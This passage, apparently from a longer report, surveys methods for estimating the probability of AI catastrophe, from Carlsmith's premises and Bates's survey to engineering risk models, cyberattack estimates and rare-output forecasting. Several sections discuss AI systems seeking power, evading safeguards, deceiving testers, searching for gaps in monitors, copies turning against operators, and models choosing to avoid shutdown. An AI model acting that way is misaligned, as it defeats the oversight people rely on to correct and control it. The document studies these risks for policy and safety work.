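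Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff reports an average chance of extinction within fifty years of 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.03% by the geometric mean. He offers these numbers as a starting point that people should adjust, and warns against treating them as final.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to split the catastrophe into steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021. It covers catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power that their makers never meant them to have. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

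1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own place in the world: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems and use them: 80%. The chance that both premises hold is 52%.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%. This brings the total down to 20.8%.
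4. Some systems in use do seek power in these ways and cause enormous damage: 65%, for a total of 13.5%.
5. Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control: 40%, for a total of 5.4%.
6. This loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%. The premise is separate because a future run by AI might conceivably turn out well.

Altogether,

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

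or about 5%.

The product is sensitive to small changes that all go in the same direction. If each of the first five premises were ten percentage points more likely, the total would rise from about 5% to 12%. If each were ten points less likely, it would fall to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence that the chance of premise 3 is 40% rather than 50%.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He does not seem to have published new figures for the premises, as Bates points out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Readers can therefore check how he reached his earlier estimate of 5%, but not how he arrived at the higher one. He may have reconsidered each premise, or he may have decided that the total was too low without yet revising the premises.

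### Multiplying the chances that humanity fails to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but has goals that keep it from destroying people. In the oversight story, some AI would destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect it and switch it off.

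Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The three philosophers therefore estimate the chance that each one fails, assuming that those before it have already failed, and multiply. They give five imaginary people's views of how likely each story is to succeed:

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
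| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ by a factor of about three. The table covers the next few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so its figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

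Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each story faces serious difficulties. A ban would need agreement among countries that each want the benefits of advanced AI. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, even as AI became more capable. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. To stay below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success, for example, would have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail.

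This challenges anyone who dismisses the danger as speculative, since the ways of surviving are speculative too. But the arithmetic is the same kind as Carlsmith's, because each survival story is a way for a premise in an argument for doom to be false. A perfectly consistent person who used both methods for the same event and deadline would get the same answer, but real people probably wouldn't. It feels even-handed to give four survival stories a 50% chance each, or six alarming premises a 50% chance each, but the first puts the chance of catastrophe at 6.25% and the second at 1.6%.

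### A range for each premise

A single number for each premise leaves out how unsure people are about it. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The survey used premises close to Carlsmith's, but it set no deadline and assumed that somebody invents AGI. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which Bates offers as the best estimate of the risk.

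The reason for the fall is easier to see with two premises and two people. For each premise, one person says 90% and the other says 10%. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. Picking one answer at random for each premise gives four equally likely products: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are below 25%, and the geometric mean of all four is 9%. One low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

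The typical result has fallen from 25% to 9%. But if the four results are equally likely to be right, the overall probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, which is still 25%. The same reasoning applies to the patient with two possible diseases.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, show this for Carlsmith's premises, which they built into an interactive computer model. When they replaced his single numbers with wider and wider ranges, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. They explain it with an identity from probability theory. For two uncertain quantities x and y,

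E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far x and y rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero, and the average of the product is simply the product of the averages, however uncertain each one is.

The same uncertainty can make the world look more dangerous instead of safer if the premises describe survival rather than disaster. Nate Soares has argued that humanity survives only if several things all go right. Suppose there are two such things, and the same two people give each of them 90% and 10%. The typical chance of survival is then 9%, so the typical chance of doom is 91%. The averages don't depend on the framing in this way.

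Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, where it works well. They estimated the chance that we are alone in the galaxy as the share of simulated galaxies with fewer than one other civilisation. That share grows as the inputs become more uncertain. But the overall chance of an AI catastrophe is an average across the simulations, and greater uncertainty does not change that average.

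The 1.6% is therefore a poor substitute for the 18.7%, though the spread of results is still informative. About half of Bates's simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. If these results describe how the world might be, it would be very valuable to find out which kind of world we live in, because a government should act very differently in a low-risk world than in a high-risk one. Bates makes this point too, and it holds despite the criticism of the headline figure.

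Martin and colleagues' model also lets users combine Carlsmith's premises with evidence from reference classes and choose how much weight to give each. If the premises gave 5% and the reference classes 1%, a simple weighted average would be 4% for someone who trusted the premises three times as much, and 3% for someone who trusted both equally. Participants in a later workshop recommended equal weights. Users can easily see how each weighting changes the result, but the model can't determine which weighting is right.

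### Objections to multiplying the steps

Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the steps are related. This weakens critics' common objection that the steps are not independent. But people find it hard to think conditionally. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires estimating how likely AI is to take over in a world where it has already evaded its makers' control and done enormous damage. Such an AI is presumably formidable, which makes takeover more likely, but the damage might also have alarmed governments into acting, which would make it less likely. The workshop participants struggled with this question because some of the worlds they had to imagine also contained well-behaved AI that could help with defence.

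Dependence is a more serious problem for the simulations, because they assume that the uncertainties are unrelated. In the example with two people, suppose the one who says 90% is a consistent pessimist and the other a consistent optimist, and one of them is right about both premises. The possible results are then 81% and 1%, which average 41% instead of 25%. With five such premises the average would be 30%, compared with 3% if the answers were unrelated. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and the model by Martin and colleagues also leaves out the correlations. Some correlation seems likely because, for example, if alignment turns out to be easy, that should lower the chances of several later steps at once.

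In principle, adding steps is not enough to make a catastrophe look unlikely, though critics also complain that it is. If a new step is almost certain given the earlier ones, it should get a probability close to 100% and barely change the product. In practice, people are reluctant to write 99%. Someone who never goes above 95% can't put the chance of catastrophe above 74% with six premises, or above 60% with ten, whatever the evidence. When Bates merged some of the premises, leaving four, the geometric mean hardly changed, though extremely low results became rarer. This suggests that the exact number of steps mattered little in that survey, but it is only one test on one set of answers.

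A list of steps can also leave out whole routes to catastrophe or survival. Carlsmith's premises cover AI that seeks power on its own account, but not terrorists who use AI to make a plague or a gradual collapse with no single culprit. So even if he were right about every premise, 5% would be too low for the total risk from AI. Leaving out a survival story, by contrast, makes destruction look too likely. Adding a fifth story with a 20% chance of success would cut every total in the table by a fifth, so the moderate optimist's 6.25% would become 5%. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few candidates, such as rival AI systems that hold one another in check or a long run of good luck, but regard them as special cases or increasingly unlikely over thousands of years.

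The most important objection is that nobody has measured the inputs. Engineering models of specific AI harms can use some measurements, but Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise is a degree of belief, and so are his other five figures. Multiplying the six gives another degree of belief, which can be more coherent than a figure given without any working but can't be better founded than its inputs.

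The usual reply is that smaller questions are easier to judge and easier to argue about. Bates's survey gives some support to the claim that they are easier to argue about. The answers of the 14 people who considered themselves experts multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The two sets of answers are close on most premises but differ on whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower all of humanity, which the self-described experts put at 75.9% on average and the whole group at 57%. That premise accounts for more than half of the gap, and comparing totals would not have revealed this. Evidence that smaller questions are easier to judge correctly is harder to find. The survey also asked directly for the overall risk, and the average answer was 23.2%. This is close to the 18.7% from the premises, but it shows only that the respondents were fairly consistent.

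### How such methods have done elsewhere

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method by how well it uses the little evidence available, how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are. No method was best on all four criteria.

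Two teams of scientists estimated the risk that laboratory research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a worker catches the virus and the safety measures then fail to contain it, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Laboratory infections have happened before, so this risk should be much easier to estimate than the risk from superintelligence. Teams using the same method can still reach very different results if they choose different inputs, so showing every step in a chain of premises doesn't make the result reproducible.

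Beard and colleagues argue that researchers should keep making estimates, because anyone who has to divide money and effort between dangers needs some estimate of each. They recommend wider use of structured expert elicitation, especially the Delphi technique. Their sharpest criticism is of researchers who keep quoting poorly made estimates when better ones exist. They also accept weak methods for a limited purpose. When evidence is scarce, a person's starting probability strongly influences the final one, so even a rough argument can help if it leads to a more reasonable starting point. Reference classes seem well suited to this, and Freitas-Groff claims little more for them.

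Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review in 2020. He found that the easiest methods to use tend to give the worst results, so better estimates generally take more work. He also questioned how often anyone needs the probability. A decision-maker needs it only if it could change the decision, and a cheap safeguard worth having at a risk of 0.1% is also worth having at 10%.

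## Can engineering risk assessment produce the number?

Carlsmith described one broad route to catastrophe and had no measurements for any of its steps. Engineers who assess AI risk try to improve on this by listing many specific routes and using test results and incident records where they exist. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, a method nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s.

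Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. List the hazards. Assessors work through a catalogue of the AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and networks it can reach, and the parts of society it might harm. They suppose that one entry is as advanced as it plausibly could be while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They have to consider a system that succeeds at something harmful as well as one that fails at something useful.
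2. Map the paths to harm. Assessors trace the consequences of an ability forwards, and trace the possible causes of a disaster backwards.
3. Judge how bad the outcome would be. The lowest of six levels of severity starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths.
4. Judge how likely the outcome is. Assessors estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, combine them, and put the result in a band such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100".
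5. Combine the results. A table turns each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a log records the evidence, assumptions and doubts behind it.

For misuse, a simple version of the fourth step is

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse given ability) × P(harm given misuse).

This is the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, but the steps are narrow enough that tests can provide evidence about some of them. If testers get past a system's safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor can use that as partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to get past it. The evidence is only partial because the criminal may be more skilled than the testers or may keep trying.

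The final score is too coarse to settle an argument about whether the probability is 10%. At the top level of severity, probabilities of 2% and 40% both score 9, while 0.02% and 0.5% both score 8. The death of 500 million people scores the same as extinction. The bands also leave a gap between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, so a risk just below Russell's limit has no band. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because an exact probability for something unprecedented would look more precise than the evidence allows.

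That is reasonable, but the scores do not give an overall probability either. The summary shows the highest scenario score, so that milder scenarios do not dilute it. If a system had 20 separate routes to extinction, each with a chance of one in 200, the total probability would be nearly 10%, but the summary would still show a score of 8, the same as for one route.

### Which technique to use

Touzet and colleagues reviewed techniques that analysts might borrow from other industries. All of them help people think through how a disaster could happen, but each has problems when applied to advanced AI.

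| Technique | What analysts do | Main difficulty with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees and event trees | Work back from an accident to its causes, or forward from a first failure | Someone has to know the branches in advance |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Ask of each part how it could fail and what would follow | A trained system has few separate parts with known jobs |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Look for harmful instructions and missing feedback, even where no part breaks | It finds hazards but gives no probabilities |
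| Bayesian network | Draw which factors influence which, with a probability for every combination | The number of probabilities soon becomes unmanageable |

Bayesian networks suit AI best in one respect, because they can show that several steps depend on the same ability. Analysts can also update them as new evidence arrives. But a factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Attackers and defenders form such a loop when they keep responding to each other.

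Touzet and colleagues complain that most existing work on AI either describes scenarios without giving probabilities or measures whatever is easy to measure without linking it to a scenario. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they fit a system's behaviour to data instead of specifying it, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI that can be proved safe.

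### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Several of the same researchers, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, have applied the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each estimating the damage from one type of attack in dollars a year.

The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state agencies that steal secrets. In between are criminals who steal data with bought passwords, break into networks by phishing, or overwhelm websites with traffic. Two models cover ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. One is for small companies and the other for large ones. Another two cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Comparing the models in each pair is meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended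 targets.

Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do. The catalogue has 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds.

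The team first estimated all these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert check each model.

They then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to turn AI test scores into changes in the four quantities. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. Experts estimated what each quantity would be, with a range, if AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. When a new system solves harder tasks, analysts can use these existing estimates to update the risk estimate.

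Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the ranges for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Asking people about all nine scenarios would have taken far longer, so the team also had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible ones. A computer then drew values at random from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

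For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of the time than without it. It was significantly higher still with AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase. Among the 14 categories of attack step, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

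The team left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the seven-out-of-nine result does not mean that AI makes most cyberattacks worse. They also assumed that every attacker uses AI fully and that no safeguard stops them, which pushes the estimates up. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The phishing model depends heavily on that ability, so the experts had to guess at it from scores on hacking puzzles.

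The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which have no fixed upper limit, than about the chances of success, which can't exceed 100%. Their answers also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave similar chances of success to the human experts but often lower figures for the other quantities, and this gap also widened as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts were more confident than the humans, especially about very capable AI. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the AI systems that people worry about most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

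### A worked example of misuse

An example with invented numbers shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose criminals attack a certain type of company, and AI brings in more attackers, lets each attack more often, and doubles their chance of success.

| Input (all invented) | Without AI | With AI | 90% range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 100 to 900 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 10 | 20 | 5 to 80 |
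| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 to $5 million |

Without AI, the annual loss is

200 × 10 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $10 million.

With AI, it is

300 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $60 million.

AI has therefore multiplied the loss by six. But the $60 million is very uncertain because the ranges in the last column are wide. If the four inputs are independent, and each is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high by that factor, the 90% range for the annual loss is about $3 million to $1.2 billion, a factor of 20 in each direction.

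Most of this error comes from uncertainty about the loss per successful attack. Knowing that loss exactly would shrink the range from a factor of 20 in each direction to a factor of about 7, while knowing the exact chance of success would shrink it only to 18. Even an excellent experiment on how much AI helps hackers succeed could therefore do almost nothing to narrow the estimate of the total. The analyst needs better records of what attacks cost.

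Two further choices matter as much as the inputs. The first is which figure to report. The $60 million is the middle of the range, but the average over all the possibilities is about $310 million because the most expensive ones raise it, and an analyst could honestly report either. The second is whether to treat the inputs as independent. If they are not, the range widens. At the extreme, where all four are high together or low together, it runs from $250,000 to $14 billion.

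Some dependence is likely. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as unrelated. That assumption can make the estimate of the combined probability far too low, as it can with an aircraft's backup channels.

### Dark speculation

SaferAI could start from attacks that had already happened. For disasters nobody has seen, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters then price them.

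The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium over the city. The instructions give the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Insurers have never paid claims for such an attack, but they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

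For AI, underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. If they gave an imagined disaster a one-in-200 chance each year and a cost of $20 billion (both numbers invented), it would add $100 million to the expected annual loss. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the writers would start again. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and each round moves a few from the third group to the second. They want writers and underwriters to work independently, which should stop people from judging the likelihood of their own stories.

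Carpenter and colleagues say the process "cannot eliminate deep ambiguity", meaning that people don't know what all the possible disasters are, let alone how likely each one is. An underwriter can't price an event that nobody has described, and the writers can't tell how much they have missed, however many rounds they complete.

The terrorism precedent also supports only half of the proposal. The Atlanta exercise estimates what the bomb would cost if it went off, but not how likely anyone is to plant it. For an AI catastrophe, the probability is harder to estimate. Underwriters are usually careful about probabilities because they lose money when they are wrong, but they have less reason to be careful if they aren't selling a policy, and nobody could file a claim after human extinction. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because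 people have to turn a vague fear into a story that someone can examine. But vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers gave a higher probability of doom when the question named a specific cause.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

In SaferAI's models, AI changes how often and how well criminals and spies do things they already did. An analyst who thinks AI will triple the number of ransomware attacks can multiply last decade's rate by three. This method doesn't work for loss of control to an AI system, because the past rate of AI takeovers is zero.

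Analysts also lack a list of the ways loss of control could happen. Cybersecurity has MITRE's catalogue, built from real attacks, but Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent. Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. The part they miss may be small for ransomware, but it could be nearly everything for a system more intelligent than its makers, which is why Soares doubts that the details matter.

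AI risk is also hard to assess because the system may respond to the safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Tests can therefore make a monitor look far more reliable than it would be against an AI system that searches for its gaps. Criminals adapt too, but they have done so for decades, so the records of past attacks reflect their adaptation.

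Copies of one system may also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against its operators. If the copies failed independently, the company could expect about one rogue and 999 others that might help to stop it. But the copies come from the same training, so whatever turns one may turn them all. In that case, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 turn at once. The average number of rogue copies is the same in both cases, but the second is more dangerous because no copies would be left to help stop the rogues. Aviation regulators guard against this kind of common-cause failure, and Wisakanto and colleagues consider the lack of methods for modelling it across AI systems a crucial gap.

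Finally, nobody has data on the last step, in which a serious incident becomes irreversible. Researchers can record cases of AI systems evading safeguards or deceiving testers, but no such case has led to a permanent loss of human control. Analysts must therefore rely on judgment to estimate how often that would happen.

This also changes which input causes most of the error. In the ransomware example, it was the loss per success. Extinction can happen only once, and the loss is known because everyone dies. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore in the probability, which could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

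### The modellers' replies

The modellers accept most of these criticisms. Murray and Wisakanto both co-wrote the workshop paper, which lists the faults of their own methods at length. Their main reply is that a risk model is useful if it helps someone make a better decision than they would have made without it, even if it doesn't predict the future accurately.

The misuse example supports this. A safeguard that halves the attackers' chance of success halves the annual loss, whether that loss is $3 million or $1.2 billion. Someone choosing between this safeguard and another that cuts attempts by a quarter can rank them without knowing the total. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that models may give different estimates of the annual damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order. The reply is weaker for loss of control, because the best safeguard against the listed paths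 may do nothing about an unlisted one.

They also recommend using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the results agree, people can be more confident in them, and if they disagree, the difference shows which assumption matters. This works only if the models really are different, because models that all assume AI's abilities are independent, or all rely on the same few experts, can agree and still be wrong.

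Modellers can check parts of a model before any catastrophe happens. They can compare a figure in it with the result of a controlled trial in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without AI. They can also vary one input at a time to see whether the answer depends on it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that passing such checks doesn't prove a model accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a documented estimate, even one accurate only to the nearest factor of ten, is better than an unexamined intuition. A documented estimate is easier to criticise, but documenting the assumptions behind a guess may also give it more authority than it deserves.

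The workshop left many problems open:

- Analysts don't know how to handle dependence without drowning in it. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45.
- They have no rule for how many scenarios are enough, or for when extra detail stops helping and only makes the answer look more accurate.
- Most models describe a fixed attack on fixed defences, although both sides change from month to month.
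- Benchmarks show whether an AI system has an ability, but not how often anyone will use it or what damage will follow.
- The world without AI, against which modellers measure its effects, is disappearing as attackers adopt it. It may soon be possible to recreate that world only in experiments.
- Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give good estimates. Language models are cheaper, but people would then be relying on AI to judge the danger of AI.
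- Nobody has agreed how well a model must perform before people rely on it, or who should build it and who should check it. Participants did agree that an organisation should not audit a company to which it also sells services.

### How the models do on the five tests

The five tests of a meaningful calculation give quite different results for a bounded harm, such as a year's losses from one type of cyberattack, than for extinction.

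| Test | A year's losses from one type of cyberattack | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Passes, though AI's share of the losses is hard to establish | Passes, apart from the cause |
| Stated method | Passes | Passes only for the paths on the list |
| Reproducible result | Passes in part | Fails |
| Checks against outcomes | Passes in part | Fails, except for some early steps |
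| Useful error range | Passes for comparing safeguards, but often not for the total | Fails to show that the risk is low |

Engineering risk assessment gets a partial pass on reproducibility because, in SaferAI's work, human and simulated experts agreed fairly well on chances of success but not on quantities. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that absolute risk levels "may not be perfectly reproducible", particularly for unprecedented events. That understates the problem for extinction, because two teams could follow the same procedure and list different paths to it.

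Cyberattacks happen every year, so cyber models can be partly checked against actual outcomes. But sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and they seldom show whether AI played a part. Careful records showing $5 billion in losses would cast serious doubt on a model that predicted $60 million, but smaller errors, even sizable ones, could go undetected.

The fifth test depends on what someone wants to prove. Suppose a government adopts Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, and analysts find five separate routes to extinction with a combined chance of one in 10,000 a year. Any routes they missed can only add to the total, so the system exceeds the limit unless the analysts overestimated those five routes by a factor of 10,000. Now suppose the five routes come to one in a billion. This doesn't show that the system meets the limit, because a sixth route that nobody thought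 of could be far more likely than the other five together.

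## How small a probability can tests or theory establish?

An analyst who adds up the probabilities of the known routes to disaster can always miss a route. Testing the whole system doesn't require a list of routes, because it can reveal failures nobody foresaw. But it can only rule out failures that are common enough to turn up during the test.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean trials want to know how large p could be before such a record became surprising. By convention, that means a chance below 5%, so they solve

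(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This means that if the rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such 300-trial tests would finish without a failure. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 1%.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Supporting Russell's limit for extinction, one in 100 million a year, would take 300 million years.

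*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is one of two papers from 1993 that are the classic statements of this problem for software. Their requirement was at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that flight computers cost too much for anyone to test more than about ten.

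AI developers can make copies much more cheaply. A million copies of a language model would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the copies would all have the same flaws and would meet much the same conditions. If a million copies of the program in Daniels and Tudor's leap-year example started on 1 March, they would complete 3 billion hours without a failure by early July. They would all fail on the next 29 February. The calculation assumes 3 billion independent trials, but the test would be closer to one trial repeated a million times.

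Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that testers can check in a reasonable time. If a program receives only one input a day in service, and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, they could expect to see a failure within 1.3 years if the program failed at the required rate. This approach might suit an AI system that makes one simple decision a day. It is little help with an AI agent that works on a task for hours, because testers have to run the whole task and then work out whether the agent did anything harmful.

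### Other evidence for reliable software

The other 1993 paper, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looks at what a person should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another s clean hours at

t/(t + s).

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and that test is the only evidence, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run another million is about one in 1,000. Greater confidence requires other evidence. Someone who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that a program will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test.

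Such confidence might come from the trend in failure rates as programmers remove faults. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would take 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that often cause errors show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause errors. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

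A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand, and it has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, the chance that it will work again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next program still has a one-in-12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof can be much stronger, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all these kinds of evidence would raise confidence somewhat, but not nearly enough.

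One recommendation is to design the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Past draft guidelines for British nuclear plants did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support a claim of that failure rate with 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

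A language model builds its answer from short pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers can read these probabilities directly, so they may be able to measure a one-in-a-million chance that a prompt will draw out a dangerous answer, even if the model has never given that answer.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied methods for estimating how likely a random prompt from a given source is to make a model produce a particular single-token output. If that probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n prompts will almost always contain no prompts that produce the output, whether the probability is one in 10 billion or ten billion times smaller.

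A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then let the public send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the small test to predict how bad the worst of the billions would be. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. According to this theory, the highest values in large samples often follow one of a few standard patterns, even when their sources are very different.

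Jones and colleagues measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have about a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. An attacker who found that last prompt could expect to succeed after about 60 attempts, although no prompt in the original test had a probability near 1.7%.

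To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If its average error and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

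They also tested whether a model would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off under different standing instructions. The average error was only five percentage points, though it was 14 in cases where no instructions in the test had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

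The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts. That seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points, since going from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as they checked. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, which the experiment did not cover.

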